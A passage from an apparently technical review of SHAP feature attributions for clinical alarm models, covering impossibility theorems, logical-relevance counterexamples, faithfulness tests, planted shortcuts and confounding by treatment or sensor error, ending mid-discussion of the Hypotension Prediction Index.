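Infant A's heart rate is exactly average, so its SHAP contribution is zero. It is still logically relevant to the alarm, because each additional beat per minute adds 0.1 to the log-odds and the alarm would have stayed silent at 111 beats per minute. Infant B's heart rate contributes +3 but is not logically relevant, because even at 60 beats per minute the log-odds would have been 0.4 and the alarm would still have sounded.

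The table omits predictive value because accuracy is a property of a model on a whole set of cases. The predictive value of heart rate also depends on how it is removed. Shuffling the heart rates among the infants and running the same model shows how much that model's accuracy depends on them. Retraining without heart rate may not reduce accuracy at all, because a pulse rate from a finger clip can take its place. Removing a measurement that an overfitted model used heavily can even improve its accuracy on new patients.

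### What one SHAP value reveals about nearby readings

Infant A's zero does not show that heart rate made no difference, though it is easy to misread that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further knowledge of the model, no SHAP value for a single case, zero or otherwise, is a reliable guide to local effect. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that made a similar inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of survival.

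Two of the theorem's premises are that the explanation method is complete and that it is linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline (the property called efficiency earlier). Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP meets both conditions. Conditional SHAP is complete, but when features are correlated it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature whose own function is zero. It is then not linear in this sense, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

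The theorem also assumes that some background cases lie outside the range of readings the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any model's behaviour inside that range with any continuous shape made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Finally, the user sees only the attribution and wants to infer how the output behaves as one reading moves within the range and the others stay fixed. The user might ask, for example, whether the output rises or falls. Under these premises, no rule for answering from the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing:

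specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity here is the lowest probability that the rule is right, taken across all models that behave in one way. Sensitivity is the same minimum across all models that behave in the other way. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the case but have the same attribution. Suppose half the background infants have a heart rate of 100 and half have 140, and the infant in question has 130. Two models are identical except for the term they add for heart rate, which is linear between the rates shown:

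| Heart rate | Rising term | Peaked term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 | 0 |
| 125 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 130 | +1 | +1 |
| 140 | +2 | 0 |

Both terms average 0 over the background, so heart rate has a SHAP value of +1 in both models. One more beat per minute raises the first model's output by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.1, so reading +1 as "a faster heart means more risk" is correct only for the first model. A designer could give this infant any SHAP value by changing the terms at 100 and 140 beats, without changing the model's behaviour near 130. Asking about a narrower range doesn't help, because the SHAP value still depends on background cases far from 130.

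The problem also occurs in simple classes of models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. For some backgrounds, the sign of the SHAP value disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50% of these functions. For example, when n = 2 and the background has an average x of 0 and an average x² of 0.75, the slope is positive if a is above 0.5, but the SHAP value is positive only if a is above 4. In about 31% of the functions, a lies between these values and the signs disagree.

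### Linear models and small trees

The theorem concerns what someone can conclude with certainty from an attribution if they know nothing else about the model. It doesn't imply that a particular monitor's SHAP values indicate the wrong direction of effect half the time.

Linear models are exempt because they aren't rich enough. If a user knows that the model is linear, dividing a SHAP value by the reading's distance from its average gives the coefficient, which is the local effect at every reading. For infant B, the coefficient is 3/30 = 0.1. The division fails only for a patient exactly at the average, like infant A, because both numbers are zero.

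The theorem does not strictly cover tree ensembles, because their outputs move in steps and its richness premise requires sloping lines, but the same construction works with steps. Suppose two heart-rate terms both equal +1 between 120 and 132 beats per minute. The first is −2 below that range and +2 above it, and the second is 0 outside it. A tree with three leaves can produce either term. With the same background as before, both give the infant at 130 beats per minute a SHAP value of +1, but increasing the heart rate past 132 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

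Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that fit it is less complex than the set that fit the prediction alone. They measure complexity with Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a set of functions can fit random noise. SHAP is uninformative in this sense if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. An informative explanation can still leave a particular question open, as the two three-leaf trees show. The result for a single shallow tree also does not automatically extend to an ensemble like that of Baek and colleagues.

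Both results concern the explanation of a single case, and many explanations together can reveal more. In a model without interactions, a dependence plot of marginal SHAP values traces each feature's term exactly, apart from a constant, so it would distinguish the rising term from the peaked one. Günther and colleagues likewise suggest that developers could supply explanations for a region around the case.

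Anyone who can run the model can use a simpler method, recommended by Bilodeau and colleagues, of changing the reading and looking at the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with no false positives and over 90% sensitivity. This assumes that the output can't change faster than a known rate, which isn't true of trees. But a tree ensemble has a finite number of thresholds, and its output is constant between them. A model the size of Baek and colleagues' has at most 62,000 splits, or about 340 on average for each of its 184 columns. Running the model once in each interval between a column's thresholds, and once beyond each end, would therefore show exactly how that column affects the output for one patient. As with marginal SHAP, some of those runs would combine readings that no real patient could have.

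### Which readings guarantee the decision

A set of readings guarantees a decision if no values of the remaining features could change it. If every reading in the set is necessary for the guarantee, the set is called an abductive explanation. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For infant B the only abductive explanation is the saturation of 84%, while for infant A it is the saturation and the heart rate together.

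Relevance can equivalently be defined in terms of change. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed, and a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in at least one of these sets. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that reversing a decision with as few changes as possible never requires changing an irrelevant feature.

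*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have the largest SHAP value. Its example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The same function could describe a monitor that warns of a loose sensor if the patient is lying still and exactly one of three saturation sensors reads low. For one patient who is lying still, all three sensors read normal and the monitor gives no warning.

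The three normal readings guarantee this decision, since without a low reading there can be no warning. All three are needed, because a single low reading would set off the warning. Whether the patient is moving is irrelevant. To calculate the SHAP values, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 16 combinations of the four features as equally likely. The value function v is then the chance of a warning given what is known:

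| Sensors known to be normal | v, movement unknown | v, patient known to be still | Added by stillness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1875 | 0.375 | +0.1875 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stillness is equally likely to become known before any sensor reading or after one, two or all three, so its SHAP value is the average of the last column, +0.172. The four values must add up to the output minus the baseline, −0.1875, and the three sensors share the remainder equally, at −0.120 each. Stillness, the irrelevant feature, has the largest value because it makes a warning more likely whenever some sensor reading is unknown, even though it adds nothing once all three are known.

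A relevant feature can also have a SHAP value of zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, describe a regression tree that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, it outputs −0.5 when x₂ is 0 and 1.5 when x₂ is 1. When both features are 1, x₁ alone determines the output. But learning x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so x₁ gets a SHAP value of zero and x₂ gets 0.25. Infant A's heart rate, by contrast, had a SHAP value of zero because it never changed the expected output.

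To see how common such conflicts are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one case, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest score. The shares of individual cases are much lower, about 10% and 0.16%. Neither count estimates the rate in practice, because most of these functions are arbitrary tables that no one would train as a monitor. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that functions whose top-scoring feature is irrelevant exist for any number of features from four upwards. They do not prove that such functions are common among trained models.

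Milder conflicts arise in ordinary trees. In the tree monitor used earlier, breathing rate is irrelevant at a saturation of 94%, but a rate of 25 breaths a minute still gets a path-dependent SHAP value of +0.02.

### Replies to the counterexamples

One reply is that SHAP was never meant to measure logical relevance. The dummy axiom doesn't require stillness to have a value of zero, because stillness changes v as long as a sensor reading is unknown. Its value of +0.172 correctly forms part of the explanation of why this patient's output differs from the average. Warnings are twice as common among still patients as among patients in general, but this patient's normal sensor readings more than cancel out that increase.

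Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply. They accept that two measures of importance need not agree, but argue that a feature that can neither guarantee nor change a decision should count as unimportant. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. Most readers would take that to be about the particular prediction they are looking at. The counterexamples refute this reading, which is natural for someone looking at an alarm, but they don't show that SHAP divides up the difference from the baseline incorrectly.

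Another reply is that the scores depend on the value function, and the critics' calculations treat all combinations of inputs as equally likely. Suppose patients lie still 90% of the time instead of half the time. Stillness is then expected, so its SHAP value falls from +0.172 to +0.034, while each sensor's goes from −0.120 to −0.124. The sensors now rank first, as the critics think they should. But stillness keeps a nonzero value, so a more realistic background can correct the ranking without making SHAP agree with logical relevance.

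### Scores that respect guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues agree that the value function is to blame, and in 2025 they proposed replacing it and keeping the Shapley formula. In their version,

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise.

For the patient with three normal sensors, v becomes 1 only when all three sensor readings are known. Each sensor is the last of the three in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 and stillness gets 0. In general, a feature gets credit only when adding it to the known features raises v from 0 to 1, which can happen only if it belongs to some abductive explanation. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

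The corrected scores always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't show how high the risk is or whether a reading raised or lowered it. They also give a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. Infant B's heart rate gets a score of 0 at a saturation of 84%, but at 85% it would get 1/2, the same as saturation, only because a heart rate below 64 would have prevented the alarm. If the designer had set the lowest possible heart rate at 70 instead of 60, the score at 85% would be 0 too.

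The corrected score also depends on the alarm threshold. In the tree monitor, a patient with low saturation and fast breathing has an output of 0.8. If the alarm sounds at 0.3, low saturation is enough to trigger it, and breathing gets a corrected score of 0. If the alarm sounds at 0.5, both readings are needed and each gets 1/2. Breathing's ordinary SHAP value is the same at both thresholds. Because the corrected score depends on the threshold, it is better suited to explaining the alarm than the risk.

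Corrected scores can also be hard to compute. For some classifiers built from logic circuits, ordinary SHAP values are quick to compute but the corrected ones are NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely. An alternative that needs less computation, sSHAP, runs the usual SHAP program on a modified model that outputs 1 for every case with the same prediction as the patient and 0 for the rest. On six small trees from earlier counterexamples, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and sSHAP never did. But if a classifier's only outputs are 0 and 1, the modification at most reverses the signs of the scores, so stillness would keep the largest score in the loose-sensor monitor.

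Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) restate the whole critique in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They answer the objection that the counterexamples depend on sudden jumps by giving a continuous function, with a limit on how fast its output can change, in which the decisive feature still gets a SHAP score of zero. They also describe nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, nuSHAP checks whether all sampled cases that share the given readings also have the same prediction, which doesn't prove that the readings guarantee that prediction. The test is weak if the sample consists of real patients and the readings are finely measured. If no other patient has exactly the same heart rate, the heart rate alone passes, as does any other reading that no other patient shares.

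In Létoffé and colleagues' comparison, nuSHAP used the artificial cases that SHAP had generated. They scored the agreement between the two programs' five top-ranked features from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the highest ranks. Average agreement was 0.69 to 0.84 for single decision trees, 0.31 to 0.53 for logistic regression and 0.05 to 0.43 for boosted trees. They see essentially no correlation in these results, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for single trees. One would also expect low agreement between programs that measure different things, and it can't show which of them is wrong.

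They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings based on SHAP. That is fair for studies that took a low SHAP value as proof that a decision didn't depend on a measurement, but it goes too far for studies that used SHAP only to describe how predictions differ from the average.

### Choosing the sense that fits the question

If a nurse asks why infant A's risk is so much higher than usual, the contributions give the answer, which is saturation alone. To find out which readings could soon change the predicted risk, the nurse needs the local effects, and heart rate is one of those readings. In a tree ensemble, local effects should be measured over a stated step, such as ten beats per minute, because a change of one beat usually has no effect.

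Suppose instead that an electrode has come loose and the displayed heart rate may be wrong. The nurse needs to know whether the classifier would raise the alarm whatever the true rate was, which is a question about logical relevance. It would for infant B, but for infant A the alarm depends on the rate. The monitor could check this without an attribution by running its classifier at every plausible heart rate.

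A hospital deciding whether to stop recording heart rate needs to know how much that measurement improves predictions. It can find out by retraining the monitor without heart rate and testing it on new infants.

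## Experimental tests of whether attributions match reliance

Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One test checks whether the attributions and the baseline add up to the model's output, and SHAP passes it by definition. More informative tests change the model's inputs or its training data and compare the effect with the attributions.

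### Replacing the top-ranked features

The most common test replaces the highest-ranked features with neutral values and measures how much the output changes. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* applied it to logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and three neural networks that predict whether a shipment goes by air. Replacing the top five SHAP features with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average and reversed 22.5% of the predictions. Replacing five random features changed the probability by 4.7 points and reversed 5.2% of the predictions.

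Of the 47 features, 43 are yes-or-no indicators, so no real shipment has an average value such as 0.1. The study therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The changes were 19.3 points for the SHAP features and 5.9 for randomly chosen features, so the impossible averages don't explain the result.

This is good evidence that the SHAP rankings aren't arbitrary. But random choice is a weak baseline, because most of the 47 features barely matter to any of the models. Any ranking that put those features last would beat it. The test also provides little evidence about the order within the top five or the size of each SHAP value.

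Tests on raw physiological signals mostly involve neural networks. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* explained a neural network's classifications with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, two attribution methods. Deleting the 20% of an electrocardiogram rated most important cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random attributions. The explanations gave 61.4% of the importance to the QRS complex, the tall spike in each heartbeat. Random deletions probably leave most of these spikes recognisable, so a program that always marked the tallest part of the trace, without using the network, might also do well on this test.

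The value that replaces a deleted input can itself change a classifier's output. In Saleh and Tabatabaei's fall-detection study, SHAP scored higher than Grad-CAM in a test that replaced joint coordinates with zeros. They measured all coordinates from the hip, so setting a foot's coordinates to zero moves it to the hip. The network's confidence may then fall because the body has an impossible shape, even if the network barely used the foot. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), a study of ECG explanations, avoids deletion tests for a similar reason, because the diagnostic meaning of an ECG lies in its shape, and a deletion changes the shape as well as removing evidence.

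The way a test fills in missing values can also affect which explanation scores better. Suppose the earlier model, which outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, is applied to a patient with a value of 2 for both features, which have a correlation of 0.9. Marginal SHAP gives the two features 2 and 0, and conditional SHAP gives them 1.1 and 0.9. If a test resets x₂ to its average, the output stays at 2, so 0 looks like the right attribution for x₂. If a test keeps x₂ and replaces x₁ with its expected value given x₂, the output is 1.8, so x₂ seems to preserve most of the prediction and 0 looks wrong. A test therefore favours the version of SHAP that fills in values the same way. This is why marginal SHAP couldn't fail in the loan-default test by Chen and colleagues.

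*EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining neural networks that analyze brain activity, also masks features one at a time, then calculates the rank correlation between the attributions and the resulting changes in output. This gives each feature its own result but, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko pointed out, misses the influence of features that can substitute for each other. SHAP would credit both features in such a pair and so score badly on this test.

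A large number of test windows can make these results look more certain than they are. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) tested ECG explanations on many heartbeats from each participant. Calculating uncertainty by participant instead of by beat considerably widened the confidence intervals for faithfulness. The same caution applies to monitors whose windows overlap.

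### Removing features and retraining

Another test is to delete the top-ranked features, train a new model on the rest and measure the drop in accuracy. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which concerns models of students' learning, prefers this test because setting features to zero mixes the effect of losing information with the model's response to unfamiliar inputs.

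Retraining the classifier without a column avoids testing it on unfamiliar inputs, but it produces a different model from the one SHAP explained. The new model may use a substitute, such as the pulse rate for the heart rate, and be just as accurate even if the original depended entirely on the deleted column.

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of SHAP and retraining disagreeing. The classifiers predict which of 199 mutated protein fragments from tumours provoke an immune response. Their inputs include the gene each fragment comes from and the type of HLA molecule that displays it on the cell. Five of the 12 model families, including logistic regression, learn a separate weight for each gene, and in these the gene received 69 to 82% of the total SHAP importance. In the six tree-based families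 it received at most 4%, and HLA type ranked first.

González then removed the gene column and retrained everything. Average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) hardly changed, from 0.719 to 0.714. Removing HLA type as well lowered it to 0.629, and every family did worse.

González shuffled the genes among the fragments and retrained the models to find out why the gene had scored so highly. In four of the five families, the shuffled column received almost exactly the same share of SHAP importance as the real one. The data contain 173 genes, so the models had learned a weight for nearly every fragment.

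A model that has memorised the genes does change its output when the gene changes, so SHAP's attribution is correct, although González presents this as a failure of SHAP. But the gene does not help with new fragments. A monitor with a column for the bed or the device's serial number could have the same problem, and a shuffled copy of the column would be an easy way to detect it.

In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) used a retraining test to compare four explanation methods for random forests on 12 data sets. For each case, they kept the 10% of features that a method ranked highest, replaced the others with averages, and trained a new forest. They then ranked the methods by the new forest's performance, with 1 the best. The average rank was 1.25 for LMDI+ (their own method), 2.17 for LIME, 2.83 for TreeSHAP and 3.75 for an older tree method. TreeSHAP also ranked below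 LMDI+ and LIME with gradient boosting.

These results support LMDI+ as a way of finding predictive features, but they are weaker evidence that it explains the forest faithfully. LMDI+ takes the splits from the forest's trees and fits a new regression to the actual outcomes. It can therefore correct some of the forest's mistakes, which helps it in this test, but an explanation of the original forest should reflect those mistakes.

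### Data and models with known answers

Simulated data seem to solve the problem of not knowing the right explanation. Liang and colleagues simulated 250 cases with 100 features, of which six affected the outcome. Those six belonged to a group of 50 correlated features, and the other 50 were independent noise. When the correlation was strong, TreeSHAP and LIME ranked the noise features above the six that affected the outcome, while LMDI+ still ranked those six first.

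That would be a poor result for someone trying to discover what affects the outcome, but it doesn't show that TreeSHAP misdescribed the forest. The signals explained only 10% of the variation in the outcome, so the forest had plenty of noise to fit. The correlated group also contained 50 features that carried similar information, so each would get only a small share of the splits. An independent noise feature has no close substitutes, and the forest may really have used it more.

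A test of faithfulness should therefore take its known answer from the model, not the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two answers differ because of a suppressor, like the motion sensor described earlier. A reading x₁ equals the target minus some interference, x₂, so the best model is x₁ + x₂. Haufe and colleagues object to methods, including SHAP, that give x₂ importance although it carries no information about the target on its own. But the model uses x₂, so an attribution that left it out would misdescribe the model.

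In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to comparing every model with one ideal explanation. Models with similar accuracy can behave differently, and a single ideal hides those differences.

Some tests use SHAP values as the correct answer. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) applies SHAP to the formula that generated its simulated data, then compares the result with the SHAP values of a trained network. Agreement suggests that the network learned the formula, but it can't show that SHAP is the right way to explain it. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains a language model's predictions from tabular data, including 1,025 heart-disease records, and uses TreeSHAP explanations of a separate XGBoost model as a "proxy ground truth". The two models could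 rely on different measurements, in which case faithful explanations should differ.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compared many explanation methods on simulated data. On time series, LIME and RISE located the relevant stretches best, and two smoothed versions of SHAP ranked in the middle, but no method came close to recovering the full correct pattern. On another task in the same framework, LIME came last and Kernel SHAP did nearly as well as the two best methods. A method's success on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence that it can be trusted on another.

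### Comparing SHAP with direct queries

In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP by directly querying neural networks trained on five standard tabular datasets, none of them physiological. They recommend such queries for finding local effects. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 cases per network. For each numerical feature, they made 20 copies of the case and varied only that feature, spreading its values over 10% of its range on either side of the original value. The networks' outputs showed whether raising the feature increased the prediction and whether the feature had an unusually large effect.

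Answers to both questions based on the SHAP values alone were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which measure how the output changes near the case, sometimes did much better.

SHAP values couldn't reliably answer the first question even for a logistic regression. In the three-reading alarm, saturation has a SHAP value of +2.5 at 92% and −1 at 99%, although raising saturation lowers the risk in both cases. If readings are spread evenly around their average, the sign of the SHAP value matches the direction of the effect about half the time. The experiment is strong evidence against reading SHAP values as local effects, but it doesn't test whether they correctly divide the prediction's difference from the baseline among the features.

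*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model, computed for two classifiers, with the effects of directly changing those features. The sizes agreed weakly, with rank correlations of 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a neural network, and the directions did not reliably agree. The linear classifier's weights indicated direction much better than its SHAP values did, with a correlation of 0.41.

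### When explanation methods disagree

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of the case. It can disagree with SHAP without either being wrong. For infant A in the previous section, whose heart rate was exactly average, SHAP assigns heart rate a value of zero. LIME would give it a positive weight, because a faster heart rate would raise the predicted risk. The two differ because SHAP measures how much a feature contributed to the prediction, while LIME measures the local effect of changing that feature.

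In the freight study, both methods passed the replacement test. Replacing the top five features with averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 points for SHAP and 16.3 for LIME. Explanations differed much more between models. The average overlap between two models' top-five SHAP features was only 0.44, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. Since each model's ranking passed the test on that model, much of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between the models.

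*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a study of radiotherapy risk, notes that similar feature rankings from different explanation methods don't establish that the highlighted features influence the prediction. Kernel SHAP and LIME, for example, both run the model on artificial combinations of readings, so they can make the same errors.

The largest comparison on physiological signals concerns neural networks that classify ECGs. Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, report that Arends and colleagues evaluated 12 attribution methods on more than 1.5 million explanations, testing agreement between methods, consistency, sensitivity to altered signals, and whether explanations depended on what the network had learned. Arends and colleagues concluded that current methods have limited reliability and need caution in high-stakes clinical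 use. The result doesn't transfer directly to TreeSHAP, because networks that read a raw trace are very different from boosted trees that read a table of vital signs.

### Explanations that look medically right

Many studies cite agreement with medical knowledge as support for their explanations. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) applied SHAP to XGBoost models that predict deterioration in emergency patients. Supplemental oxygen, oxygen saturation and breathing rate ranked high both with full hospital data and with the few measurements available after a mass-casualty incident. The study concludes that the core of the models' reasoning was preserved.

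The ranking makes medical sense, but that does not show that it reflects what the model relies on. A program that printed "saturation, breathing rate, blood pressure" for every patient without using the model would also look sensible. And when only a few vital signs remain as inputs, familiar danger signs are almost certain to rank high.

*Signal or noise*, by Arends and colleagues, criticises the assumption that explanations that "look right" are trustworthy. It cites work on images in which some attribution methods produced nearly the same heatmaps after researchers randomised the network's weights. Even if those heatmaps looked convincing, they couldn't have shown what the network had learned. *Beyond Local Inspection* measures how well ECG explanations match diagnostic guidelines, but it is more careful than most in stating that a good match proves neither that the model follows the guidelines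 nor that the explanation is faithful.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who knows that age doesn't affect the disease might then reject a correct explanation of a sound model.

If a model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation should look absurd. Safety engineers need such explanations, but a developer who chooses the explanation method with the most plausible results may discard them. Rawal and colleagues add that a model can be built or selected so that its attributions conceal what it relies on.

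### Planting a shortcut

A stronger test gives a model an improper cue and checks whether the explanation reveals it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) did this with neural networks that classify skin images. It planted a microscope artefact as a sign of melanoma at ten levels, from 0 to 90%, and measured how much of each network's accuracy came from the artefact. The study's own method, ICON, assigned the artefact more importance in networks that relied on it more.

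The test also used a timestamp as a decoy. It appeared in none of the training images but in some of the test images with the artefact. A method that measured correlation instead of reliance would give the timestamp a high score, but ICON's score for it stayed near zero.

*Mixed Signals* (2026) used a similar design for ECG networks, but audited them with language models instead of SHAP. Some networks had learned to use mains hum, a calibration pulse or the effect of a filter. Two of the three language models identified all three shortcuts, and none reported a fault in a clean network.

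A hospital analyst could run this kind of test on a boosted classifier like that of Karim and colleagues, which predicts death from one row of vital-sign summaries per patient. The analyst adds a column of made-up values for which of two makes of finger clip, A or B, each patient wore. In the strongest version, the value is B for 90% of the patients who died and 10% of the survivors, so it matches the outcome for 90% of patients. The analyst then trains a new classifier with the same settings as the original.

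Because the made-up values depend only on the outcome, the ideal classifier adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for clip B. With marginal SHAP and equal numbers of both clips in the background data, the results would be:

| Share of patients whose clip matches the outcome | Change in log-odds from A to B | SHAP value for A | SHAP value for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.81 | −0.41 | +0.41 |
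| 75% | 2.20 | −1.10 | +1.10 |
| 90% | 4.39 | −2.20 | +2.20 |

A real classifier won't learn these amounts exactly, so the analyst measures them with queries. For each patient in a separate test set, the analyst runs the classifier once with clip A and once with clip B, changing no other column. Both versions are possible because any patient could have worn either clip. The analyst then calculates the clip's SHAP value in each version and compares the difference between the two values with the change in the classifier's output. Taking the difference removes the effect of how common each clip is in the background data.

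The two numbers can differ even if SHAP is calculated correctly. Suppose the classifier learned to add 4 to the log-odds for clip B, but only when saturation is low, which is true of 20% of the background patients. For a patient with low saturation, the query gives 4. The clip's effect is 4 when saturation is known and 0.8 on average when it is unknown, and SHAP averages these two effects, so the SHAP difference is 2.4. For a patient with normal saturation, the query gives 0 and the SHAP difference is 0.4. SHAP therefore reveals the shortcut, but understates its effect for patients with low saturation and shows a small effect for the others, where there is none.

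The 50% version is the clean control. Repeating it with about 20 sets of random values shows how much credit a useless column gets by chance. A decoy column can be random during training but match the clip for 90% of the test patients. Marginal SHAP should give this decoy hardly any more credit than other useless columns, but conditional SHAP would credit it because it correlates with the clip.

Passing this test would show that the chosen SHAP method can find a shortcut of that size in one column. Shortcuts spread over many columns are harder to find. The analyst could plant one by slightly smoothing the recorded signals of the patients who died, which would change the standard deviations, minimums and maximums together. The analyst would then smooth a test patient's signals, recalculate the table and run the classifier on both versions. The SHAP values would always add up to the change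 in output, so comparing totals would not test whether the explanation is right. Instead, the analyst could show a colleague explanations from the altered and clean classifiers, without saying which is which, and ask the colleague to identify the altered one and say what is wrong with it.

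## What an attribution says about the patient

Suppose an alarm sounds during an operation and the largest bar in its SHAP explanation is labelled "low blood pressure". The anaesthetist might conclude that the low pressure raised the predicted risk, that it is a warning sign in this patient, or that raising it would make the patient safer. A faithful SHAP value supports only the first conclusion. Whether the low pressure is a warning sign depends on how the reading came about and which patients the model learned from, and whether raising it would help depends on what is causing the danger.

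### An antibiotic, a pressure sensor and a blood test

A model can use a treatment as a sign of an illness that doctors have already recognised. On a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, doctors have given antibiotics to 100 for a suspected infection. Sepsis develops in 40 of those 100 and in 18 of the other 900. A classifier that uses only the antibiotic column predicts a 40% risk of sepsis for treated patients and a 2% risk for the rest.

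For a treated patient, antibiotics have a SHAP value of +3.1 in log-odds, which correctly describes the model. But antibiotics indicate danger only because a doctor has already noticed it. The classifier has an AUROC of 0.81, but it misses all 18 septic patients whom doctors had not treated. Stopping a patient's antibiotics would lower the displayed risk from 40% to 2% and could kill the patient.

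Treatment can also hide an illness. Extra oxygen may hold saturation at 97% in a patient whose lungs are failing. In the three-reading classifier used earlier, saturation would then contribute nothing, because 97% is the average. Baek and colleagues' monitor takes as an input the oxygen fraction in the supplied gas, which an anaesthetist may raise because a child is in trouble. If a high fraction got a positive SHAP value because of this, the value would not justify turning the oxygen down.

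A sensor error can look like a warning sign in the patient. An arterial catheter measures blood pressure through a fluid-filled tube, and its pressure transducer has to be level with the heart. If the transducer is 10 cm too high, the reading is about 7 mmHg too low, so a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 79 appears as 72. SHAP would correctly attribute the higher risk score to the low reading. Lowering the transducer would correct the score without any change in the patient, so giving a drug to raise the pressure would be treating a measurement error.

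*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that detects misplaced transducers and flattened pressure waves, with sensitivities of 92 to 99% and specificities of 74 to 99%. A monitor needs a separate check like this because a reading of 72 gets the same SHAP value whatever caused it.

The decision to order a test can also be informative. Staff often measure lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, because they are worried about a patient. Suppose a model has one column for the lactate result and another for whether anyone ordered the test. Having the test adds 1.2 to the log-odds, and a quarter of the background patients had it, so the test-ordered column contributes +0.9 for a tested patient. A normal result contributes −0.4. Together, the two columns raise the predicted log-odds by 0.5, even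 though the result was normal.

Raising a patient's predicted risk because someone ordered a test can be sensible, since a nurse may have noticed something that the monitor doesn't record. But if the hospital starts testing everyone, the test column will raise the average log-odds by 0.9 without any change in the patients. Updating the background data would then hide the problem, because every patient would match the background in that column. The column's SHAP value would be zero, and the excess risk would move into the baseline.

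Causal Shapley variants can address the effects of interventions, but they need a causal diagram, which for this model would have to include the staff's decisions.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial score from 0 to 100, built into Edwards Lifesciences monitors, that uses the arterial pressure wave to predict hypotension. Its developers defined hypotension as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The 2018 development paper describes a logistic regression with 23 features, chosen from 3,022 individual features and more than 2.6 million combinations. The exact formula is secret. In patients outside the training data, the index had an AUROC of 0.95 five minutes before an episode.

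Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, found one detail of this result hard to believe. At some alarm threshold, the index seemed to detect more than 60% of coming episodes with almost no false alarms. They traced this to the way the developers had selected their cases:

- For a hypotensive event, they took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before the pressure fell below 65, whatever the MAP was at that moment.
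- For a non-event, they took the midpoint of a 30-minute stretch in which MAP stayed above 75 throughout, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotensive event.

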